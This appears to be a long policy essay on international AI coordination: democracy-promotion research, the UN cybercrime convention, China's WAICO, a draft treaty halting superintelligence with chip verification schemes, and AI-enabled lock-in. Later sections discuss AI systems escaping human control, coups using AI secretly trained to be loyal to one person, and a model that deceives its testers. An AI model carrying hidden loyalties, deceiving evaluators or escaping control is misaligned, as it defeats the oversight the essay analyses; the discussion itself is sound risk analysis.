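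Meyerrose (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion*, presents a harder problem for supporters of coordination. She found that among new democracies, membership in the organisations most closely associated with promoting democracy made elected leaders more likely to weaken their own country's democratic institutions, a process known as backsliding. Membership was also associated with weaker checks on the executive and less developed political parties. Her explanation, which is close to Moravcsik's, is that these organisations concentrated on elections and on the ministers they dealt with, and neglected courts, parliaments and parties. Their membership requirements also settled many policies in advance, which left the parties less to argue about.

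Countries that joined the European Union after the Cold War had to adopt thousands of pages of existing European law, and officials negotiated most of the details. This may have produced better rules on food safety, but it gave new parliaments little practice in debating them. *Eroding democracy from the outside in* (Meyerrose 2026) extends the argument into a general theory of democratic backsliding. Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) suggest that integration also helps aspiring autocrats because other governments expect membership to make a country more democratic eventually, so they hesitate to punish its leaders for offences that look minor one at a time.

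Membership may not be the main cause of backsliding, however. Samuels, in *The International Context of Democratic Backsliding*, points to political changes after the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001, inside the powers that once promoted democracy, including the United States. On this account, organisations stopped producing democracies because their strongest members lost interest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the Trump administration rapidly dismantled the funding and institutions the United States had built over more than fifty years to support democracy abroad. Pevehouse's data end in 1992, so the pressure he described may be weaker now.

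An AI treaty would also have less leverage than the organisations Pevehouse studied. The European Union could require candidates to hold free elections because they needed the Union more than it needed them. The other members of a ban on advanced AI would need China to join, so they couldn't require it to hold elections. A club of democracies that offered smaller countries access to AI could more easily set such conditions. It would probably do more than a global treaty to promote democracy among its members, but less to slow the AI race.

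### The UN cybercrime convention

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime shows what can happen when an authoritarian government proposes a treaty. The main treaty on cybercrime used to be the Budapest Convention of 2001, negotiated through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Russia never signed it. In 2017 Russia proposed a UN treaty instead, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi*. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin drafting one. The United States and the European Union's members voted against.

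They then took part anyway. *CoE at the Signing Ceremony of the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, reports three years of negotiations involving up to 155 countries. The General Assembly adopted the text by consensus on December 24, 2024. Just Security, an online legal journal, reports that observers expected only about 30 countries to sign at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but 71 states and the European Union signed, according to the United Nations. Canada, New Zealand and the United States did not. The convention takes effect only after 40 states have become parties, and it remains open for signature until December 31, 2026.

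Supporters stress the treaty's benefits for poorer countries. UN News (2025) describes it as an opportunity for governments in the Global South to get training, technical assistance and real-time cooperation with foreign police. Criminals who steal from people in Kenya may keep their data on a server on another continent, and a country outside the Budapest Convention may have no quick way to request it. The treaty also covers crimes that few people would defend, including online fraud, child sexual abuse and the distribution of intimate images without consent (TechCentral.ie, 2025).

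Critics worry that governments will use the UN cybercrime convention for purposes other than fighting cybercrime. States must share electronic evidence about any "serious crime", which the convention defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries that includes insulting the ruler, criticising the government or having sex with someone of the same sex. Ian Tennant, who follows the convention for the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime, reports a fear that authoritarian regimes could use the treaty as a weapon. He also notes that large technology companies stayed away from the signing ceremony in Hanoi, though they hold much of the evidence that police want. The choice of Hanoi was controversial because of Vietnam's record of punishing online speech.

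The final text is nevertheless far from what Russia wanted. A 2021 Russian draft included crimes of extremism and of inciting "subversive" activities. None of the convention's 11 offences is a crime of political opinion. One clause forbids governments from interpreting the convention as permitting the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. A government can also refuse another state's request if it has good reason to believe that state wants to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

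In the last days of the negotiations, Iran asked for a vote to delete the clause on suppressing rights. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Many governments in the majority were not democracies, so their form of government was a poor predictor of their votes.

These safeguards work only if the government that receives a request wants to use them. The right to refuse protects a Russian dissident in Germany much better than one in Belarus. The Council of Europe's *Director General Participates in Signing of UN Convention against Cybercrime* similarly says that success will depend on whether governments uphold the safeguards in practice. But Russia and Belarus could already cooperate against dissidents without a UN treaty. The treaty adds the most danger in countries whose governments are less protective than Germany's but less willing to help Russia than Belarus's.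 Officials there may hand over data because the treaty seems to require it and nobody has the time or training to look into the request.

Authoritarian governments probably have a little more influence than they would without the new convention. Russia put a subject on the world's agenda though most rich democracies opposed it, and police in repressive states will have another channel for requests. The General Assembly has also asked negotiators to keep working on an additional protocol, which could bring back some of the crimes they left out. But more than a hundred governments committed to a limit on how anyone may interpret the treaty, and poorer states will get help they had reason to want.

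The 60 countries that lost the vote in 2019 could no longer choose to have no treaty. If they had stayed out of the negotiations, the remaining states could have written something closer to Russia's draft, although fewer countries would probably have signed it. By taking part, they made the treaty more respectable and much less dangerous. Democracies may face the same choice over AI if other states start writing the rules without them.

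### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of that month. By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

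SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 countries in WAICO. They include Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, Myanmar and most of Central Asia, but also Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Senegal and Dominica. On a rough count, 25 of the 37 are autocracies, not counting disputed cases such as Pakistan, Serbia and Georgia. WAICO would probably fit Debre's definition of a dictators' club if it were a regional organisation.

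Its formal rules don't give China special powers. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that a council of all members makes the decisions, normally by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, as long as two-thirds of the members attend. This leads to the following numbers if everyone who attends also votes:

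| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes to win if only that many attend | Votes to win if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras says 13 votes are enough among 29 members and one vote is enough among three, but a two-thirds majority takes 14 votes when 20 members vote and both votes when two do. His concern about the early stages is still sound, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China and two allies could start the organisation and adopt its rules of procedure before most signatories had joined.

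China would have one vote in 38, or 2.6 per cent, and the other members could in principle outvote it. The autocracies on SESEC's list, about 25 in all, would have just enough votes for a two-thirds majority among 37 members, and would fall short if even one of them were misclassified. It is also far from certain that they would vote together, since Vietnam and China are rivals in the South China Sea, and Iran and Oman want different things from almost everyone.

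Informal influence is a better reason to expect Chinese control. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is the only member with AI near the world's frontier. A government that depends on Chinese models, data centres and training will be reluctant to vote against China. Members' contributions will follow the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, but the council can also accept money from companies and individuals. If Chinese technology companies became large donors, equal votes would give other members even less influence. A dissatisfied member can leave with a year's notice.

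WAICO has few powers so far, and its agreement covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to help members build their skills, match those who need technology with those who supply it, and coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions allows it to inspect laboratories or limit computing power. Magliveras thinks it could eventually adopt binding principles without a new treaty and use them to shape debate at the UN. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that in November China became the first member to approve the agreement.

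The main argument for WAICO is about which countries get a say. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it in Shanghai, saying "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Görgen, who advises Brazil's industry ministry, fears that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums will manage the economic transition for their own members and leave other countries to deal with the consequences. WAICO offers Brazil a vote in an organisation whose standards may matter, which the American plans do not.

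European analysts are more suspicious. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, one contributor describes WAICO as an attempt to normalise a Chinese alternative to rights-based AI governance. The contributor considers China's leadership more aspirational than effective for now, but thinks dismissing it would be a mistake. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will shape the standards or adopt Chinese ones.

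Without WAICO, China would still sell AI to most of these countries, train their officials and lobby at the UN. So far the organisation has therefore shifted very little influence over the most powerful AI. American and Chinese companies still hold that influence, along with the two governments that can overrule them. WAICO has probably given China a more respectable way to promote its standards. It could also give authoritarian members more of the legitimacy and technical help that Debre and others describe, especially if "capacity building" comes to include tools for watching their citizens.

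WAICO also does nothing to slow the race, so it gives nobody more time to think. Any benefit to reflection has to come from its smaller members. Officials in Zambia or Senegal will make better decisions than they could before if training allows them to test a model themselves and reject a supplier's claims, but not if it only teaches them to operate Chinese systems. Once the council is working, a useful sign will be whether it ever adopts a standard that China opposed.

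## How enforcement powers and a single authority affect later reflection

An agreement that slowed AI would need powers that WAICO and every other international body lack. In every country with enough computing power to matter, an enforcer would have to find the chips, monitor what their owners do with them and stop anyone who broke the rules. These powers could protect the years people need for reflection, but they could also help a government stop its subjects from reflecting, and advanced AI might make that suppression permanent.

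### What a strict treaty has to enforce

One of the most detailed draft agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Its researchers think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a halt that could last for decades.

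The limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could start a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the ceiling would rule out new models even at that scale. People could keep using existing models.

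To enforce the ceiling, the authorities would have to know where the chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would use supply records, electricity data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers to search for existing chips, and they would track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

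If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in practice, a group of 16 would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. That limit looks tight enough only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10<sup>22</sup> operations would achieve what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, and 16 unmonitored chips could perform them in about a week.

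For this reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions. If one of them came close to superintelligence anyway, members could disrupt its work.

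An Executive Council would govern all this. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, but it could admit others. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the next systems carefully.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central AI facilities, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with hardly any public oversight. A halt would give everyone else time to set up institutions that could govern such a system. To limit abuse, they recommend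 multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency. They note that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what scientists may publish about nuclear research.

This reply depends on a small group of people coming to rule, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider unlikely because they expect developers to lose control of superintelligence. A reader who shares that view has a good reason to want the treaty, but the reason is that it raises *p*, the chance that human choice settles the outcome. The comparison with ten powerful owners matters more to a reader who expects alignment to succeed.

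The enforcement powers also differ in how much they threaten reflection. Counting chips mostly inconveniences the owners of data centres. Tracking researchers affects the people who know enough to tell the public whether the limits still make sense, and a ministry that wanted to silence a researcher could classify his work as forbidden. The draft lets the United States and China each verify compliance independently, so neither could hide violations from the other by corrupting a shared inspectorate. But each would be looking for the other's secret AI projects and would have little reason to object if the other mistreated its own scientists.

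### Less intrusive checks

How much inspectors would need to see depends partly on technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares ways for one country to check another's claims about its chips and models.

| Check | What the inspecting side sees | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | The site and its equipment | Permission to enter; it could start at once |
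| Chips prove where they are by how quickly they answer servers around the world | Possibly only the general area | Hardware that protects each chip's secret key, so that nobody can fake its location |
| Owners keep a log of their work, and inspectors rerun samples of it | Samples of the work | A data centre that both sides trust not to leak them |
| Inspectors limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips | The equipment, but no code | Small changes to existing technology, and physical access |
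| A sealed processor beside each chip compares the chip's memory with the work its owner declared | Only whether the two match | Perhaps less than two years of design and testing for one version, which owners could then add to existing chips |

The limit on data works because training and ordinary use place different demands on the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge numbers of small corrections, whereas an answer to a user's question is a short piece of text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside could therefore still answer users efficiently, but it could not usefully join other groups in a large training run.

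Most of the methods in the study need years of research and development. Until they are ready, physical access can often substitute for them, so a treaty drafted during a crisis would probably put foreign inspectors inside data centres. Governments may not want to allow that much access, so early work on the technology could make a treaty less intrusive and easier to agree on.

Hiding information from inspectors doesn't always limit their power, though. The sealed processor could also control which other chips a chip may work with. Whoever wrote its rules could then restrict the owner's machines from another continent. They would have much more power than an inspector visiting in person, even though the processor would reveal almost nothing about the owner's business.

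The draft treaty mainly controls training because it assumes nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous to run. If the treaty is delayed until a model can do a large part of AI research by itself, Scher and colleagues say, the authorities would also have to control how people use AI, which would take more invasive measures.

### Tyranny without rivals

Abusive enforcement would do limited damage if people could later correct it. Past tyrannies ended, and Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, asked why in a book chapter he quoted on Econlib (2005). Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people live fairly normal lives again after Mao.

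Caplan argued that a totalitarian government can last only if each generation of leaders finds successors who still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, it must also let those future leaders learn from abroad to avoid falling dangerously far behind, and what they learn demoralises them. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it would lose little by shutting out such influences. Caplan concluded that movement towards world government was the great political danger.

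In a second passage from the chapter, posted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could bring about such a government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat."

That conclusion depends on how dangerous the other disasters are. Of all the risks in the book, which included AI, only nuclear war made Caplan hesitate. Scher and colleagues start from the view, common among experts, that AI has roughly a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Anyone who agrees with them can accept Caplan's 5 per cent and still want a treaty, especially since 5 per cent over a thousand years is only about half a per cent per century. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* multiplies several guesses to get a similar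 figure, below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. But both estimates average over futures with and without a world government, and the risk must be higher in the futures that have one. 80,000 Hours also worries that a totalitarian government might capture a global enforcement body, but it thinks the world may need such a body anyway and is unsure how to weigh that need against the risk.

Rivals can also prolong a tyranny. One reader of Caplan's 2005 post replied that a world government would leave a would-be despot without a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for emergency powers. But Stalin and Mao found plenty of enemies at home. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who suffered under a world government could not escape by moving to another country.

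Outside pressure also destroys restraints that people might want to keep. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) mention in *AGI and Lock-in* that Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world authority would face no outside pressure, so it could make a ban on dangerous weapons last much longer than Japan's did, but it could also keep a bad ruler in power longer. The world government that Assadi lists as a cure for value erosion has the same drawback.

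An AI treaty would fall far short of a world government. Under the draft, the United States and China would still compete for trade, allies and prestige, and their citizens could still see how other people live. Most of the pressure that Caplan describes would remain under a ban on large training runs, but it might not remain under a joint project that owned the only superintelligence. *The Time of Perils* (2025) finds support in several theories of international relations for expecting some world system of governance, and argues that such a system would reduce the risk of extinction. If the world will eventually unite whatever anyone does about AI, a treaty would mainly affect how early the system appears and what form it takes.

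### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically possible to keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to try it.

An institution with AGI could preserve its founders' goals by storing a whole artificial mind that understood them, and consult it about each new case. A written constitution, by contrast, leaves later readers to guess what its drafters would have thought about new problems. Copies would protect the stored mind against damage. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among three would go wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and among five about once in 100,000. An attacker would have to strike all over the world at once to destroy every copy.

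The institution then needs AI systems that reliably pursue the stored goals. Nobody has solved this alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version would be enough. The systems would only need to match human abilities. They could also be slow and expensive, because an institution in full control could forbid everyone else from running better ones.

Even a loyal system's goals might change as it learns. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state. For an important decision, it could start several copies from that state, explain the situation to each in a different order, and check whether they reach the same conclusion. If some argument kept changing the copies' conclusions, the institution could prevent its systems from being exposed to it, and with enough power it could keep the argument from everyone else too. Finnveden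 and colleagues mention the extreme option of halting progress in philosophy, which would protect the institution's goals by ending reflective deliberation.

Finally, the institution must be impossible to overthrow. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal machines would do every essential job, so strikes and mutinies would achieve nothing. The institution could even assign a machine to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. That is far too expensive for a whole population, but a hundredfold fall in prices would reduce it to $880. Less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping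 into space.

They are least sure about the middle two steps, alignment and drift prevention. They are most confident about stability on Earth over millions of years, because a civilisation that gave up growth and new technology would face few situations its founders hadn't foreseen.

AI could also remove the weaknesses that ended earlier dictatorships. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of change in the Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Both can be true if the average dictator loses power long before old age, while the most secure ones, like Stalin and Mao, die in office. An AI system that carried on a ruler's aims would solve the succession problem, and replacing soldiers with machines would make a coup much harder.

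Some of the resources needed to keep institutions stable are the same however long the institutions last. Finnveden and colleagues give the central enforcement of international agreements as an example. Once governments have set this up, making the arrangement last ten or a hundred times longer might take few extra resources. Even if the founders built institutions to last only a few decades, their successors could extend them step by step.

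Stability can also protect reflection. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every kind of change except those that people had endorsed in advance, such as voting or moral argument. A long reflection would need something like this, or the first group to lose patience could end it. They list as a weakness of their definition of lock-in that it covers both a generation that rashly makes its first idea permanent and a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Reflection plays a much larger part in the outcome in the second case.

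### Whether democracies would consent

Goldstein and Salib object that Finnveden and colleagues' argument leaves out politics. It assumes an institution more dominant than any in history, and Goldstein and Salib think the main question is how one could arise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create it. But plural democracies promise their citizens that no group will win for good, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why the many groups in these societies would accept an arrangement that broke that promise. Groups that want to bind themselves can already use contracts, laws and elections, some more binding than others, and Goldstein and Salib don't see why anyone would prefer a bargain that machines enforce forever.

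They also doubt that rulers would be safe from revolt. New technology might give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and AI systems might have goals of their own that bring them into conflict with the rulers.

As Finnveden and colleagues note, a world government has not been technically feasible for very long, so its absence so far is fairly weak evidence about the future. The point about consent is stronger, and it suggests that elections, courts and divided powers are the best protection against lock-in. But it applies only to dominance established by agreement among democracies. Any serious halt would need China as a founding party, and China's government has not promised anyone a chance to replace it.

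Democracies sometimes agree to permanent controls. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members, including most of the world's democracies, extended it indefinitely. Any member can still leave with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003. A treaty against superintelligence could hardly allow that, since one departure might defeat its purpose. Democracies might therefore accept a much more binding commitment for safety than they would for any other reason.

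### A world government that nobody voted for

One project could also become dominant without any agreement if it got far enough ahead. MacAskill and Hadshar explain how in a note for Forethought. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. It could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

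How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues and how much the project relies on outsiders. Other countries could threaten to go to war or to withhold parts needed to make chips unless they received a copy of the system. But they would have to understand what was happening and agree on a response in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been very different and much riskier.

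Forethought thinks a joint project of several governments is more likely to rule the world than a project led by one government. The joint project would have more military power, it could include every country that makes essential parts for chips, and fewer strong rivals would remain outside it. Forethought still prefers the joint project, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Such coordination therefore makes a world government more likely but a dictatorial one less likely. The overall effect depends on how well the members can restrain one another.

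A coup could also give a few people control of a project or a country. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how AI might help them. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that did the same work would remove this obstacle, especially if someone had secretly trained them to be loyal to him. Hadshar also described a slower route, in which elections continue and voters receive generous payments, but a small group of company owners chooses the candidates and makes the important decisions.

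Oversight can prevent one abuse of power while making another easier. If officials could inspect laboratories, a company would find it harder to stage a coup, but the officials could abuse their new power. Auditors who searched models for secret loyalties would stop a company from hiding one to seize power, but they would also stop it from hiding one that disabled the models if a president tried to misuse them.

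A treaty that gathers chips in monitored facilities poses a similar problem. Anyone who seized those facilities would control a large share of the country's computing power, and the government would already have mapped their locations. Scher and colleagues accept that a country that broke the agreement could move quickly because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might delay such a country by a further decade or more and would leave coup plotters less to seize, but people would lose the everyday uses of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. A treaty could still monitor the chips if many countries hosted the facilities, though inspectors would have more sites to watch.

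### When coordination raises or lowers the risk

The chance of permanent unreflective rule by people, *L*, is the product of three others:

$$L = d \times u \times k$$

Here *d* is the chance that some actor becomes dominant, *u* is the chance that this actor is unreflective and tries to make its present values permanent, and *k* is the chance that AI lets it succeed. Like the earlier formula, this one is only a way to keep track of the factors, and the numbers below are invented.

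| Invented case | *d* | *u* | *k* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Halt, while it lasts | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Joint project whose members can block one another | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Joint project that one government captures | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.29 |

The halt does best because it keeps *k* low. A government that captured the inspectors could do terrible things, but without AGI it would still depend on soldiers, police and engineers who could refuse orders, and its leaders would still grow old. But *k* stays low only while the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one of the conditions for ending it, so the halt could lead straight to one of the last two rows. Its lasting value for reflection would then depend on whether governments used the time to decide who should control that project and how others could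 stop those in control.

With these numbers, a joint project is safer than the race only if *u* is below 0.3. Admitting more governments doesn't guarantee this, because the members also need their own experts and some way to halt the project, and they must not all depend on the same ally for their security. Elections don't guarantee it either, since Christiano found it unclear whether a totalitarian society or a global democracy would be more prone to early lock-in. The figures for the race also leave out the risk that AI systems escape human control. Racing makes such an escape more likely, and an escape would end human reflection as surely as a dictator could.

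Having several great powers doesn't fully protect later reflection. Hadshar pointed out that AI systems might one day enforce agreements forever, if the technology proves possible. Rival governments could then permanently divide the world's resources, and each could rule its own share without fear of invasion. Washington and Beijing might find such a bargain easier to reach than a treaty that made either answer to anyone else. The bargain would be easier to reopen later if human officials enforced it, because they can change their minds or refuse orders.

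## Whether joint decisions are reflective ones

A joint project is less likely to become a dictatorship if its members can block one another, but it isn't necessarily more thoughtful, because governments can reach a decision together without any of them reconsidering what it wants.

Suppose one government wants to allow training runs up to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and another wants a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. They might split the difference, which would be bargaining over fixed aims. They might trade, with the first government accepting the lower limit and the second giving up autonomous weapons in return. Or they might argue, and the first government might come to want a lower limit itself if the second's scientists demonstrated that a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations had deceived its testers. Only argument of this kind counts as reflective deliberation, because bargaining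 and trade don't require anyone to learn or revise anything. But bargaining and trade can still give more weight to the values of people who have reflected.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a government was persuaded or struck a bargain, since a delegate who has just won a concession may prefer to say that the other side's reasons convinced him. Persuasion is the more likely explanation when a government changes its position without getting anything in return, and keeps the new position when doing so goes against its interests.

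### Whether people who reflect would agree

If careful reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, reflective governments would have little to bargain about. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think reflection probably wouldn't produce such agreement.

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute much of this agreement to how useful these things are for almost any purpose. Once technology provides plenty of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants both favour curing malaria, but the first might end up designing lives of unbroken bliss that the second considers nearly worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. With much more of it, small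 differences in how they reason could lead them to very different views.

Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, doesn't reassure them much, because people naturally approve of the history that produced their own values. Much of that progress also came from mistreated groups that organised and demanded better. The roughly 200 million chickens slaughtered each day can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

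Better advice may not help people who don't want to reconsider their aims. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put that outlook into practice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to use superintelligent advisers in the same way. Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, while a 5 per cent return on their combined wealth would be about $800 billion.

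A council of highly reflective governments could therefore still deadlock. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in partial agreement, in which a minority reaches the right view, cares enough to act on it and bargains with everyone else. That minority might be as small as one person in a million. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

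### Trade between different values

Trade works best when people want different resources. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where it exists. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two views, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom build a society whose members have both.

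The gains from trade are much smaller when each side wants as much as possible of its own favourite thing. With two equal parties, trade can at most double the value for each, because even a perfect compromise would only give each side what it could have achieved with both shares. Usually no such compromise exists. For example, two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods can't both use the same galaxy. Either group would probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist.

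Reflective people could still get a good deal of what they want this way. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it takes few resources, the few who do care can offer the others something in return for improving it, provided they have something to offer. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban activities that only a minority values. They also note that people may vote to show loyalty to their group, and that a procedure that satisfies people's preferences can produce a very different result from one that combines their best guesses about what is right. For example, most shoppers might vote for cheap meat even if most of them would also say, if asked, that factory farming is wrong.

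### Paying for what everyone values a little

A 2026 Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor describes a kind of trade that improves as more people join. The trade concerns moral public goods, which are things many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty in distant countries.

Imagine 100 equal parties, each of which values a unit of some moral good at 0.05 of what the unit costs. A party that buys one alone pays 1 for something worth 0.05 to it, so nobody buys any. If all 100 buy one unit each, every party pays 1 and the 100 units together are worth 5 to it.

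| Parties that each pay for one unit | Value to each party | Gain after the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | +4 |

Each party still values a unit at 0.05, so none has changed its mind. This moral concern was too weak to affect anyone's spending before, but under a binding decision it determines part of what everyone spends. The table also shows why Davidson and colleagues tentatively favour spreading power widely, since a single ruler with these values would never buy the good, and neither would a council of ten.

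In their own, more extreme illustration, there are ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person values a dollar spent on private projects, such as simulations of themselves, five billion times as much as a dollar spent on a good everyone values. That shared good gets nothing if one person owns everything, or if people have equal shares but can't coordinate. If they can coordinate, $99 trillion goes to the shared good and the remaining $1 trillion to basic needs.

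Each party would rather let the others contribute. In the example with 100 parties, a party that refuses while the other 99 contribute gains 4.95, compared with a net gain of 4 if it joins them. The parties could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough of them join. Any one party could block a contract that requires all 100 signatures, and if the contract requires only 90, each party has to consider whether its own signature matters.

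Suppose each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of signing, and contributions beyond the ninetieth achieve nothing. A party's signature is then decisive about 13 per cent of the time, and the party gains 3.5 when it is. About 46 per cent of the time, the contract has enough signatures without the party, which wastes 1 by signing. The expected gain and loss are both about 0.46, so the party has no clear reason to sign. With 10,000 parties and the same gains for each if the contract succeeds, a signature is decisive only about 1.3 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is roughly ten times the expected gain. Davidson and colleagues find that such contracts usually fail among populations of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains from trade are enormous.

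They therefore think taxation by governments is the best method available. Between states, moral public goods likewise need an authority that can make members pay, and such an authority brings dangers. A small council of governments might manage with a contract, since each member's signature would obviously matter.

Expecting to pay for a shared good can also discourage reflection. A person can avoid paying by ceasing to care about the good, and Davidson and colleagues worry that advanced technology could let people alter their own values for this purpose. Governments could do something similar without new technology. For example, a finance ministry that might have to pay for the welfare of digital minds has a reason to avoid finding out whether they suffer.

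### Where trade breaks down

All these gains depend on whether people give more when each dollar does more good. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, regardless of how much good it does. If that continues, coordination won't increase their giving. Spreading power among more people can even reduce total spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 1,000 units of wealth, everyone wants only one unit for private use, and everyone values a unit of the shared good at 0.005. A dictator would keep one unit and spend 999 on the shared good, while 100 people who coordinated perfectly would keep 100 and spend 900.

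People may also share bad goals. Davidson and colleagues mention a society that coordinates to punish wrongdoers excessively. Or people might prefer to coordinate within a smaller group. A nationalist who values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as benefits to humanity would value a deal with a billion compatriots ten times as much as one with 10 billion people. Since states already have tax systems and patriotic voters, national projects seem more likely to attract money than universal ones.

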